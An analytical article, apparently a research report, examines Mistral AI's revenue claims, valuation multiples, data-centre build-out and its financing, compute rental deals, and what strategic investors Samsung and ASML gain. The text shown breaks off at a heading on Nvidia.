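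The $20 million starting figure appears to conflict with earlier reporting. The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* relays a *Financial Times* report from before the Series C, in which Mensch said revenue had tripled since early 2025. Tripling $20 million gives a run rate of $60 million, but the same report gives annual sales of "more than $100 million". The $20 million may have left out some income, such as one-off projects, in which case the twentyfold growth is overstated.

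Growth multiples can mislead when the starting revenue is small. In March 2025, Mensch told Fortune (2025) that revenue had grown 25 times in a year but would not give the starting or ending figure. If the later figure of $20 million is right, Mistral's annualized revenue was about $800,000 in early 2024.

The figures from the Series C in September 2025 are for contract value, the amount customers have agreed to pay, which becomes revenue only as Mistral delivers the service. BeBeez reported that Mistral had signed contracts worth more than €1.4 billion since its launch, with an annual contract value above €300 million. Columbia Gorge News put the contracts at €350 million a year. Four months later, Maddyness called the €300 million "annual recurring revenue", a term for income that a company expects to repeat every year.

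The €300 million figure more likely refers to contract value than to annual run rate. It was worth about $354 million in September 2025. If Mistral had already been earning at that rate, its run rate would have grown by only about 13% by January, in a year when it supposedly grew twentyfold.

### A billion by the end of the year

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg TV asked Mensch about revenue. "We should cross a billion by the end of the year," he said. He didn't give a currency or say whether he meant the year's total or the annualized rate of sales in December. Citizen Digital's *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026) took him to mean more than €1 billion in 2026 revenue. Maddyness included the words "in revenue" in the quotation, perhaps because someone had translated it into French and back.

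Three weeks later Mensch gave the *Financial Times* a clearer target of $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. In April Forbes reported a target of around $80 million a month by December, a run rate of about $960 million. Both targets are for Mistral's rate of sales at the end of 2026.

The ambiguity came back in May, when Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. The official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), gives his target for the end of the year as "1 milliard de revenus" (a billion in revenue). In August, Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, again wrote of more than $1 billion "in revenue". Nolan also dated the $400 million run rate to 2025, although it was based on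 sales in January 2026.

The two readings imply very different revenue for 2026. If monthly sales rise from $33 million in January to $80 million in December, revenue for the year comes to between $640 million and $680 million, depending on whether sales grow by the same percentage or the same dollar amount each month. To earn $1 billion during the year from the same start, with sales rising by an equal dollar amount each month, Mistral would need sales of $133 million in December, a run rate of $1.6 billion. The currency matters too, since €1 billion is about $1.16 billion. Forbes's monthly figure fits only the run-rate reading in dollars, so Mensch almost certainly meant that.

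| Date | Figure | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Well short of $50m | Revenue earned | Forbes |
| January 2025 | $20m | Run rate | PYMNTS |
| 2025, before the Series C | Probably above $100m | Annual sales, basis unclear | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | Above €1.4bn in total | Signed contracts | BeBeez |
| September 2025 | €300m to €350m a year | Signed contracts, sometimes called recurring revenue | BeBeez, Columbia Gorge News, Maddyness |
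| 2025 | $200m | Revenue earned | Forbes |
| January 2026 | Above $400m | Run rate | PYMNTS |
| January 2026 | "A billion" by year-end | Target, basis and currency not stated | Citizen Digital |
| February 2026 | $1bn by year-end | Target for recurring revenue | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | About $80m a month by December | Target for monthly revenue | Forbes |
| May 2026 | "1 milliard" by year-end | Target, basis and currency not stated | Assemblée nationale |
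| September 2026 | $1bn by year-end | Target for recurring revenue | Landauro and Howcroft |

The September entry comes from Bergqvist, the chief financial officer, who told Landauro and Howcroft that Mistral was "on track" for the target. Their article gives no current run rate, so the table's most recent actual figure is from January.

Even less is known about Mistral's losses. Forbes reports that Mistral is not yet profitable because of what it spends on computing and data, but doesn't say how much it loses. Filed accounts would settle much of this, though they would need to cover the whole group. In early 2026, *Annonce n° 1957* (2026) in BODACC, France's official bulletin of company notices, recorded a company called Mistral Compute 9. It has a single shareholder, €1 of capital and Mensch as president, and its business is buying and renting out computing hardware for AI. If companies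 like this one hold the chips and the loans that paid for them, the parent company's accounts alone won't show either in full.

### Multiples for Mistral and its rivals

At the June price of about $23 billion, Mistral was worth 58 times a revenue run rate of $400 million, or 23 times a run rate of $1 billion. The September price raises those multiples to 62 and 25. None of these multiples is a fair measure, because the higher ones compare a summer price with winter sales and the lower ones count sales that Mistral hadn't made yet.

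A fairer estimate uses the run rate in August, the last full month before the deal. If Mistral was on track for $80 million a month by December, it was selling $58 million to $63 million a month in August, an annual run rate of $700 million to $760 million. The deal valued Mistral at 33 to 36 times that run rate. This estimate depends on Bergqvist's "on track" claim being accurate.

Comparisons with other companies go wrong in the same way when the valuation and the revenue come from different months. In *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, a note for the research firm Sacra, Asplund divided OpenAI's $500 billion valuation by its $20 billion run rate to get a multiple of 25. By April, Forbes valued OpenAI at $840 billion, which is 42 times the same run rate. The table below pairs figures as close in time as the published numbers allow.

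| Basis | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation in April 2026 ÷ 2025 revenue | $14bn ÷ $0.2bn = 70 | $380bn ÷ $4.5bn = 84 | $840bn ÷ $13bn = 65 |
| Run rate, late 2025 to early 2026 | $13.8bn ÷ $0.4bn = 34.5 | $380bn ÷ $14bn = 27 | $500bn ÷ $20bn = 25 |
| Run rate, August to September 2026 | $24.8bn ÷ about $0.73bn (estimate) = 34 | $965bn ÷ $47bn = 21 | $852bn, no matching run rate |

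Mistral's multiple of 2025 revenue looks ordinary for the group. That row makes Mistral look slightly cheaper relative to its rivals, because its $14 billion valuation dates from the previous September and theirs were newer. At the September 2026 prices, the multiples of 2025 revenue are 124 for Mistral, 214 for Anthropic and 66 for OpenAI.

Anthropic's growth makes its multiple of 214 less absurd than it looks. Its run rate more than tripled in six months, from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in August, so last year's revenue is a poor measure of the company. Mistral is aiming to multiply its run rate by 2.5 in eleven months. Investors paid more for each dollar of Mistral's current sales than for each dollar of Anthropic's, even though Anthropic was growing faster and was already more than sixty times larger. Of the comparisons here, this one makes Mistral's price hardest to defend.

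One partial answer is that Anthropic's investors agreed on $965 billion before August, when its run rate was presumably lower, which would put the multiple they paid above 21. Another is that a small company has more room to grow. At unchanged valuations, Mistral would need to add less than $2 billion of annual sales to bring its multiple down to 10, while Anthropic would need nearly $50 billion.

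### The growth that the price requires

At the September price, Mistral's multiple falls to 10 when its sales reach $2.48 billion a year. The growth this takes depends on where the run rate stands at the end of 2026 and on how long investors are willing to wait:

- growth needed per year = (starting multiple ÷ 10)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

| Run rate in December 2026 | Starting multiple | Growth needed in one year | Each year for two years | Each year for three years |
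|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn (target met) | 24.8 | 148% | 57% | 35% |
| $700m (target missed) | 35.4 | 254% | 88% | 52% |

Growth of 35% a year would only keep the price unchanged, so the Series D investors would make nothing. That rate doesn't look demanding if Mistral meets its target, because it will have just grown 150%. For the investors to earn 25% a year for three years, the price must almost double, to $48 billion. At ten times sales, Mistral would then need $4.8 billion of revenue, which takes growth of 69% a year, or more if it issues new shares. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, which has invested in Mistral, told Forbes that Mistral would become a $100 billion company unless it "screwed it up". At the same multiple, that valuation needs $10 billion of revenue.

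Nor is ten times sales cheap. For a company that keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, it is 50 times annual profit.

### Whether the contracts support that growth

Mistral's best evidence for the price is the length of its contracts. If all of them were still running, €1.4 billion of contracts at €300 million to €350 million a year would last four to five years on average. Marjorie Janiewicz, the chief revenue officer, told Nolan that most customers were on "very large strategic" deals lasting several years. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry that plenty of private companies had chosen to work with Mistral for five or seven years. This revenue is worth more than the same amount from monthly subscriptions, because customers can't leave as soon as a rival releases a better model.

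But the contracts known from September 2025 are not enough to reach the target. They were worth at most about $410 million a year, roughly the run rate of January 2026. The rest of the billion has to come from deals signed since then, and Mistral has not announced their total.

Mistral had more than 100 large customers when its run rate was $400 million, an average of about $4 million each. It had more than 125 in September, so a run rate of $1 billion would mean about $8 million each. Most of that growth would have to come from existing customers spending far more, or from a few very large new contracts. Either is plausible, but both would leave Mistral more exposed if one big customer cut back.

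Demand for suppliers outside the United States also supports the price, and it strengthened after Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. It is unclear how much of Mistral's revenue depends on this demand. The Decoder reported in February that about 60% of revenue came from Europe, and Forbes reported in April that 40% came from customers elsewhere. In May Mensch testified that Europe accounted for 75% and France alone for about 30%. In August Nolan again gave 40% for customers outside Europe. Europe's share is unlikely to have risen to 75% and fallen back to 60% within six months, so at least one of the figures is out of date or calculated on a different basis.

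Mensch estimated that public bodies, which have the strongest political reasons to buy European, made up about 20% of software revenue, half of it in France. Most software revenue therefore comes from companies, which can switch to an American model if it works better or costs less.

### What the revenue costs

Mensch said at Davos that Mistral would probably spend about a billion on chips and related infrastructure in 2026, roughly equal to the annualized revenue run rate it expected to reach in December. Spending of $1 billion would be about 50% more than Mistral's likely revenue for the full year, $640 million to $680 million. The gap is wider if the amount was in euros, as Maddyness reported.

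In May Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was spending a billion on research and development in 2026. The two amounts may overlap, since the chips that train models are a research expense. If they don't, Mistral is spending around three times its revenue, not counting sales staff pay.

Chips last for several years, so their yearly cost in the accounts will be smaller than the cash Mistral pays upfront. Spread over five years, €1 billion of hardware costs €200 million a year. Mistral still needs the full €1 billion at the start, and it will need to buy again when the chips wear out or become outdated.

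The value of a dollar of revenue also depends on what Mistral sold to earn it. Mensch gave the inquiry the example of a one-gigawatt data centre used for hosted AI. Building and equipping it costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and it can generate about $20 billion a year in sales of tokens, the small units of text or other data by which AI companies bill their customers. That leaves half the revenue as *gross margin*, the share that remains after the direct costs of providing the service. Mistral doesn't expect to reach that scale before 2028, so its margin today may well be lower.

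Other parts of the business have different costs. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines pay for the hardware, and Mistral charges them for a licence, which should leave it a higher margin. Mistral also sends engineers to work in its customers' offices, and Forbes noted that a chunk of its revenue comes from this kind of consulting, where each new project needs more staff. Mensch described the margins on basic cloud services, such as storage and virtual machines, as very thin and told the inquiry that nobody could build a large business by starting with them.

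Renting out computing power could now become a much larger part of Mistral's income, particularly if the billions Microsoft agreed in July to spend on Mistral's infrastructure are payments for capacity. Mistral set its target of a billion before that deal. If rental income makes up a large part of the December figure, Mistral could meet the target while selling less software than investors expected at the start of the year.

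If Mistral had a run rate of $1 billion and a gross margin of 50% on everything, it would have $500 million a year left to pay for research, sales and profit, and the September price would be about 50 times that. If $300 million of the revenue came instead from renting out chips at a 20% margin, $410 million would be left, and the price would be about 60 times that. The 20% is invented, and the real split is unknown. Mensch estimated the public sector's share of revenue only for "la partie logiciels", the software side, and did not say how large that side was.

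## How much computing power the money can buy

Mistral trained its early models on machines rented from cloud companies. It approved its own computing business in April 2025, according to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. Its first Nvidia racks arrived that July, and its first outside customers in March 2026. In September 2026 Mensch said Mistral would eventually rely entirely on capacity it builds itself. Mealha quoted him as saying that the compute Mistral owns will "grow around 100%" in the next five years. He probably meant that Mistral would own about 100% of the computing it uses, because merely doubling what it owns would leave it far short of its target of 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by 2030.

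Mensch's testimony to the parliamentary inquiry in May, published by the Assemblée nationale, gives a rough idea of how much owning chips saves over renting them. He said €10,000 a year rents half a GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, and that a GPU draws 2 kilowatts. A megawatt therefore supplies 500 GPUs, which would cost €10 million a year to rent. By his figures, owning the same megawatt of capacity costs $10 million a year, or about €8.6 million at the September exchange rate used throughout this section. That saves 14%, but the saving disappears if the chips stand idle for much of the year, because an owner pays for them anyway. Mensch gave round numbers, so the true saving could easily be half or twice as large.

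Mistral also wants guaranteed access to computing capacity. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes capacity in Europe as scarce and difficult to secure. Most of Mistral's customers still run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts, but some want Mistral to supply the machines too.

### The sites

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, where it works with the data-centre company Eclairion. VentureBeat reported that the site had a capacity of 40 megawatts and was being used to train models from early 2026. In March seven banks lent Mistral $830 million towards 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for the site. Linklaters, the banks' law firm, says these chips bring Mistral's total capacity to 44 megawatts. Gide, which advised Mistral, says the loan was made in two currencies, about $720 million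 and €94 million. The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026) called this Mistral's first debt financing, although the Series B had reportedly included some debt. Two of the lenders, BNP Paribas and HSBC, are also Mistral customers.

In May Mistral announced a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, for *inference* (running finished models to answer users' requests). Two weeks later, Režić (2026) reported in *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty* that the data-centre company Digital Realty would host a 10-megawatt Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus. This is probably the same project. VentureBeat gave the opening date as the third quarter of 2026, and Techzine gave it as 2027.

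In February, Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter (2026) announced a €1.2 billion investment in the Swedish site, at Borlänge, and said it would open in 2027. Press reports put its capacity at 23 megawatts. EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the site, according to Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre*, and construction had begun by July.

| Site | Size | Published cost or financing | Partner | Opening |
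|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 40 to 44 MW | $830m bank loan towards the chips | Eclairion | Early 2026 |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | None | Probably Digital Realty | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| Borlänge | 23 MW | €1.2bn | EcoDataCenter | 2027 |

As of December 2026, Bruyères-le-Châtel is the only site publicly confirmed to be running. Mistral's timeline ends in March, so it doesn't show whether Les Ulis opened on schedule.

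The three sites add up to 77 megawatts at most. Mistral's target for the end of 2027 is 200 megawatts, so it needs at least another 123 from sites it has yet to identify. Linklaters says Mistral aims to "secure" that capacity, which could mean signing contracts for it rather than having it running by then. Mistral's August announcement gives the gigawatt target as "up to 1 GW", which leaves room for less. Vucense mentions a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, but it is unclear how much of that Mistral would use.

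Electricity may hold Mistral back as much as money. Loupia (2026), in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*, reports that a grid connection can take up to nine years in the most congested parts of the Paris region, longer than it takes to get permits and construct the building. Projects that may never be built can lengthen the queue. A company that wants a gigawatt by 2030 can't start from an empty site there, which helps explain why Mistral puts its chips in other companies' buildings. In Sweden and probably at Les Ulis, Mistral "owns" capacity in the sense that it owns the machines and rents the space.

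Mensch told the inquiry that France's electricity surplus averages nearly 9 gigawatts, and predicted that most of it would go to whichever companies could pay to use it first. *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mistral wants cheap French nuclear power reserved for European firms. Reserving it would help Mistral compete with richer American buyers, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for a grid connection.

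### What a megawatt costs

Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips and the equipment that links them. The rest pays for the building, cooling, grid connection and electricity. Mensch's figure of $50 billion for a gigawatt over five years is about €43 million per megawatt. He said electricity makes up around 10% of the cost of producing tokens.

The French telecoms operator Orange and the New Zealand investor Morrison plan to build a 400-megawatt data center for €3 billion, according to Bada (2026) in *Orange et Morrison lancent un data center souverain en France*. That is €7.5 million per megawatt, so far below Mensch's figure that it almost certainly covers the building but not the chips.

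| Part of the cost | Per megawatt over five years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and storage | €31m | What remains of the total |
| Building, cooling and grid connection | €7.5m | Orange's plan, assuming it excludes chips |
| Electricity | €4.3m | Mensch's 10% |
| Total | €43m | Mensch's $50bn per gigawatt |

This breakdown combines figures from two companies, and Mensch may not have counted electricity in the $50 billion. If he didn't, the chips' share is even larger.

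The $830 million Bruyères-le-Châtel loan gives a partial check. At 2 kilowatts each, the 13,800 new chips need about 28 megawatts, so the loan comes to $30 million, or €26 million, per megawatt. Dividing by Mistral's total of 44 megawatts would give $19 million, but that total probably includes chips it had installed earlier. Gide says the loan will "contribute to" buying the chips, so the full price was presumably higher, which fits the €31 million in the table.

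The Swedish project gives a higher total. If €1.2 billion pays for 23 megawatts:

- cost per megawatt = €1.2bn ÷ 23 = €52m
- capacity for €3bn = €3bn ÷ €52m = 58 megawatts
- cost of a gigawatt = €52m × 1,000 = €52bn

But the €1.2 billion may well cover more than those 23 megawatts. The two companies called it a "long-term investment" that includes data centres, computing capacity and "localized AI capabilities". BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) says Mistral will lease capacity from EcoDataCenter and the "first facilities" will open in 2027, so the sum could include years of rent or later buildings. At Mensch's €43 million per megawatt, 23 megawatts would cost just under €1 billion, leaving about €200 million for other things. The €1.2 billion could also leave out some of the chips, in which case €52 million per megawatt is too low.

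The two estimates differ by only about 20%, and some of that could be due to size, since Mensch was describing a site more than forty times larger. Both come from Mistral and its partners, so they aren't fully independent. Still, €43 million to €52 million per megawatt is a usable range, and at those prices €3 billion buys 58 to 70 megawatts. The same money would buy 400 megawatts of Orange's buildings, so a price per megawatt means little unless it's clear whether chips are included.

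Even the 58-megawatt estimate assumes that Mistral spends the whole round on data centres. Mistral also promises more research and expansion abroad in its announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). If half the money goes on those, the other half buys 29 to 35 megawatts.

In July, AFP reported that Mistral was putting €4 billion into data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe (New Vision, *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power*, 2026). By the same arithmetic, that pays for 77 to 93 megawatts. This would cover the three known sites but less than half of the 200 megawatts planned for 2027, though partners might pay for much of the rest.

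The largest AI data centre now operating is Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the power capacity of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If Mistral spent the whole round on data centres, it could buy 6% to 7% of that capacity. Building an equivalent would cost Mistral €41 billion to €49 billion, roughly twice its €20 billion valuation. If Mistral reaches its planned gigawatt in 2030, its sites combined will have slightly more capacity than Colossus 2 had in 2026.

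### Borrowing against chips and contracts

The $830 million loan was worth about €714 million. If Mistral had raised that by selling shares at the Series C valuation of €11.7 billion, the buyers would have received 5.8% of the company. Mistral borrowed the money instead, so its existing shareholders kept that 5.8% and the company took on fixed repayments.

Companies can only borrow on that scale if they have collateral. A bank that lends against chips can sell them or rent them out if the borrower stops paying. Customer contracts are better still, because the bank can arrange for customers' payments to Mistral to go towards the loan first. Research doesn't provide such security, and even a successful open-weight model is worthless as collateral because anyone can download it for free.

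The Bruyères-le-Châtel loan is *limited-recourse*, meaning the lenders can claim the project's assets and income but have little or no claim on the rest of the company. Linklaters calls it the first loan of this kind for GPUs in Europe. The Decoder pointed out that Mistral was unlikely to be profitable soon. That would worry a bank relying on the whole company for repayment, but repayment of this loan depends more on whether the site itself earns enough.

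Equity therefore goes further when a company uses it to cover only part of each project:

- total spending = equity ÷ (1 − share borrowed)

| Share borrowed | Total spending on €3bn of equity | Capacity at €52m per MW | Capacity at €43m per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €3bn | 58 MW | 70 MW |
| 50% | €6bn | 115 MW | 140 MW |
| 70% | €10bn | 192 MW | 233 MW |
| 80% | €15bn | 288 MW | 349 MW |

If Mistral borrowed 70% of the cost, the round could pay for about 200 megawatts, provided that none of it went to research. To reach a gigawatt on €3 billion of equity, Mistral would have to borrow about 93% of the cost, and a 7% fall in the value of the sites would then wipe out the shareholders' stake. At a more realistic 70% debt, a gigawatt needs €13 billion to €16 billion of equity, equal to four or five more rounds like this one. Unless partners put up most of the money, anyone who buys Mistral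 shares because of the 2030 target can expect a lot of dilution.

Borrowing also magnifies losses. Suppose a site costs €1 billion, including €800 million for chips, and Mistral pays with €300 million of its own money and a €700 million loan at 8% over five years. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Customers pay €300 million a year, running costs are €50 million and loan repayments are €175 million, which leaves Mistral with €75 million. If the site loses a quarter of its income, it can only just cover its running costs and repayments. If it loses a third, it falls €25 million short every year, and Mistral has to add cash or default.

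After two years, Mistral would still owe about €450 million. If newer chips had cut the old ones' resale value to 40% of their purchase price, the banks could sell them for €320 million. The banks would lose €130 million, and Mistral would lose its €300 million. Falling resale prices and departing customers are also likely to coincide, because better chips from Nvidia make the old ones hard to sell and give customers a reason to leave. A limited-recourse loan would protect Mistral's other assets from the banks, but Mistral would still lose the machines it trains on.

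### Renting capacity to others

Long contracts are the obvious protection, and Mistral has been selling them since August. Under its *European Compute Units*, a customer commits money now for several years of access to capacity that Mistral will build later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that customers commit for around five years and can't leave early. The first five customers are ASML, the travel-technology firm Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state institution Caisse des Dépôts. The headline overstates the sale, because a gigawatt is the capacity Mistral hopes to build. The amount these five have bought is not public.

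O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand explain in *La Machine #88*, a newsletter of The French Tech Journal, that lenders want signed customers before they finance a data centre, while customers want to see the data centre before they sign. The units break this deadlock by moving risk to the buyers, who may get their capacity late or pay 2026 prices for ageing chips in 2031.

Stanciuc objects that ASML is also a Mistral shareholder, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be. That is a fair point about the market, but a bank mainly cares whether ASML will pay its bills, which depends little on why ASML signed.

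Microsoft is the largest known buyer of Mistral's computing capacity. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) jointly announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" under which Microsoft will use part of Mistral's new capacity, with thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that customers of Microsoft's cloud will also be able to use Mistral's data centres in France. Microsoft is paying for computing, despite the word "fund" in that headline, and its president, Brad Smith, said the deal included no new stake in Mistral.

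Neither company has given the price, the length of the contract or the number of megawatts. As a rough guide, at Mensch's full cost of $10 million per megawatt a year, $2 billion over five years would pay for 40 megawatts, nearly as much as Mistral had running at the time. Most of Microsoft's capacity probably doesn't exist yet. Mistral's cloud page lists older Nvidia chips but not Vera Rubin. The contract is already useful to Mistral, however, which told AFP that it gave the company "greater visibility to speed up the financing" of its computing business.

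Nvidia seems to be a customer too, since Gide says Mistral will make capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel available to it. If Nvidia pays for that capacity, some of the income supporting the banks' loan will come from the company that sold Mistral the chips.

Renting out bare machines is the least profitable way to use them. By Mensch's figures, a megawatt costs €8.6 million a year and brings in about €10 million when Mistral rents out the GPUs, a margin of 14%. The same megawatt brings in about €17 million if Mistral runs models on it and sells the output. Mensch gave the example of a model priced at €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens. A buyer as large as Microsoft has probably negotiated a discount, so the deal may add much more to Mistral's revenue than to its profit.

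Some of the models Mistral runs for customers now come from other developers. In August it began offering GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same machines and with the same service guarantees as its own models. Mistral said customers need different models for different jobs. This lets Mistral earn hosting income without paying for a training run, and keep customers who prefer another developer's model. But any other hosting company can download and offer the same model, so Mistral has to compete on price, reliability and location.

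Mistral AI's documentation page *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) shows how quickly models are replaced. Mistral listed GLM 5.2 on 6 August and by 29 September was directing customers to its successor, GLM 5.3. Chips that can run whichever model is in demand are safer for Mistral and its lenders than chips whose income depends on Mistral's own models staying competitive.

### The criticism of the strategy

Mistral's founders set out to build small, efficient models and give many of them away. When the company announced the gigawatt plan and the Chinese model on the same day in August, many people on social media concluded that it had given up on building the best models and become a European cloud provider. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand describe this reaction and reject it. They argue that training a leading model takes a huge burst of spending with each new generation, whereas running models for businesses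 brings in steady income. On this view, a company with limited money can sensibly invest more in running models without giving up on training them.

Mistral replies that its purpose always implied infrastructure. In *Mistral Compute*, the 2025 announcement that launched its computing business, the company says that open models alone won't put AI in everyone's hands, and that "two or three powerful companies" should not own all the infrastructure. Mensch gave the inquiry a financial reason, that the gross margin on hosted models pays for research and especially for training.

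The argument about purpose is reasonable, since open models are of little use to a business with nowhere affordable to run them. The financial argument is weaker for now, because Mensch's estimate of a 50% margin is for a gigawatt of hosted models, while Mistral has 44 megawatts and a large contract to rent out machines. Mensch also testified that training models takes dozens of megawatts, so Mistral can't give Microsoft much of its current capacity without slowing its own research. Microsoft's capacity will have to come mostly from new sites. If those open late, Mistral will have to either delay capacity for Microsoft, its largest known computing customer, or slow work on its next model.

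## What Samsung, ASML and Nvidia get for investing

Samsung, ASML and Nvidia all do business with Mistral and bought shares in the September round. Microsoft, by contrast, will get computing capacity from Mistral under a contract and bought no new shares to secure it. A fund like PSG Equity makes money from Mistral only if the shares gain value, but a strategic investor can accept a poor return on them if the relationship brings it something else, such as more productive factories, a say in what Mistral builds, or orders for its own products.

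### Samsung's chip factories

Samsung will use Mistral's technology, including the Mistral Large model, to develop its own models for designing and making chips. Samsung said the uses include detecting defects and tuning equipment, and that it hoped to shorten development times and make yields steadier in memory and logic chips.

*Yield* is the share of a factory's chips that work. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a small drift in one machine can ruin chips that nobody tests until weeks later. As a hypothetical example, suppose a wafer holds 500 chips and 60% of them work. If a model that reads inspection data and machine logs helps engineers raise the yield to 63%, each wafer produces 315 good chips instead of 300, and the factory's output rises by 5% without a new building. A chipmaker that can already sell everything it makes would therefore pay for a small improvement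 in yield.

The models will run on Samsung's own computers. Park explains that the chip division works with many technologies that South Korean law protects, so Samsung can't easily give an outside AI service its designs, process settings or yield figures. This restriction favours Mistral, which specialises in installing models on customers' machines.

Samsung could have bought all this as an ordinary customer. It described the shares as support for "long-term technology collaboration", which is too vague to show what the stake adds. It has not published any results from the partnership, which it announced only in September 2026.

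### Whether the investment secures memory chips

The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* explains that AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed data to the processors fast enough to keep them busy, DRAM to hold the data in current use, and solid-state drives to store the rest. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips and takes more factory capacity to produce than the same amount of ordinary memory. When Samsung and its main rivals, SK hynix and Micron, make more HBM, they have less capacity for everything else.

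New factories take years to build and need machines that are also scarce. ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers. In October it warned that it could not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Its most advanced machines cost about $400 million each. A JPMorgan analyst cited in trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) thinks next year's are already sold out. The same article reports that ASML plans to expand production capacity by 30% in each of the next two years.

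In a shortage like this, a buyer wants a contract that guarantees deliveries, and a memory maker wants orders that justify a new factory. Several journalists have explained Samsung's investment this way. In April The Korea Times quoted an industry official who thought Mistral was seeking a reliable chip supply from Samsung. Leprince-Ringuet wrote in July that, because of the shortage, Samsung's money would give Mistral "a significant strategic asset". In September Park described the deal as partly a way for Samsung to win AI companies as future chip customers.

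None of them reported a signed supply contract, and neither Samsung nor Mistral mentioned one when they announced the investment. When Micron announced its deal with Anthropic in June 2026, it listed a memory and storage supply agreement, joint work on memory design, the use of Claude inside Micron, and an investment in Anthropic's Series H (Micron, 2026). Samsung and Mistral announced an investment and the use of models, but no supply agreement or joint design work. Samsung would have had little reason to hide a supply agreement when its rival had just publicised one, so there probably wasn't one in September. The companies may sign one later.

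Samsung's shares alone do little to secure Mistral's supply of memory chips. If the July reports about the size of its investment were right, Samsung owns less than 5% of Mistral. A €1 million discount on memory would cost Samsung €1 million and might raise the value of its stake by less than €50,000. Samsung would do better to sell scarce chips to the highest bidder, unless a contract required it to supply Mistral.

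Mistral gets most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside Nvidia's processors. Nvidia buys the memory and packages it with the processor, so Mistral couldn't use its own supply of HBM without designing its own chips. A direct agreement with Samsung would more likely cover storage drives and memory for ordinary servers. A data centre can't open without these, but they wouldn't get Mistral any more processors.

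Samsung, too, has ties to Mistral's competitors. It became a memory partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project in October 2025, and StorageReview lists Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as investors in Anthropic's Series H. Mistral's lead investor therefore also owns part of a much larger competitor. Samsung has a chance to sell memory to whichever of these companies grows fastest.

### ASML's seat and its results so far

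ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 for about 11% of the company. I-Connect007 reported that ASML made a profit of €2.1 billion in the quarter when it invested, so the stake took about eight weeks of profit. By the third quarter of 2026, ASML was earning €1.3 billion in less than four weeks.

ASML (2025) said it wanted to use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations so that its customers would get better machines sooner. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the best way to do this was through a partnership that "goes beyond a traditional vendor-client relationship", and that the work would also make Mistral more valuable. That increase in value helps explain why ASML bought shares. If ASML's engineers teach Mistral how to build models for chipmaking, Mistral can sell what it learns to others, including Samsung. As a shareholder, ASML gets part of the profit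 from those sales, which it would not get as an ordinary customer.

ASML also received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which gives it an advisory role in decisions about strategy and technology. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took the seat. He can argue for models that suit engineering work and will probably hear about changes of direction early, but ASML has announced nothing that gives it a veto.

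ASML has bought stakes in important suppliers before. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®–ASML's Mistral AI investment strategy* lists its 2017 purchase of 24.9% of a Carl Zeiss business for €1 billion. The comparison with Mistral is loose, because ASML can't build its most advanced machines without Zeiss's optics but could replace Mistral's models with another company's if those worked better.

The first results are promising but limited. In April Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) listed the initial uses as checking software for problems, searching machine logs for the cause of a fault, and writing technical documentation. In June ASML (2026) reported that in early pilots the models found certain errors more than 70% faster than before and as accurately as engineers did. ASML didn't say how many faults it tested or how common they are. On a $400 million machine that lasts ten years, every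 idle hour wastes about $4,600 of the purchase price, so in a hypothetical case where a diagnosis took three hours instead of ten, the machine's owner would save about $32,000.

ASML and Mistral are also working on optical proximity correction, which alters the pattern on a chip's stencil to compensate for distortions in printing. ASML completed an early test of a generative AI tool with a customer in January 2026, four months after it invested. In June it reported other AI results, including the exploration of 12,000 machine designs, but didn't credit those to Mistral. All these figures come from ASML, a large shareholder that benefits if Mistral looks successful, and none shows how much money ASML has saved or earned.

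### Nvidia as shareholder and seller

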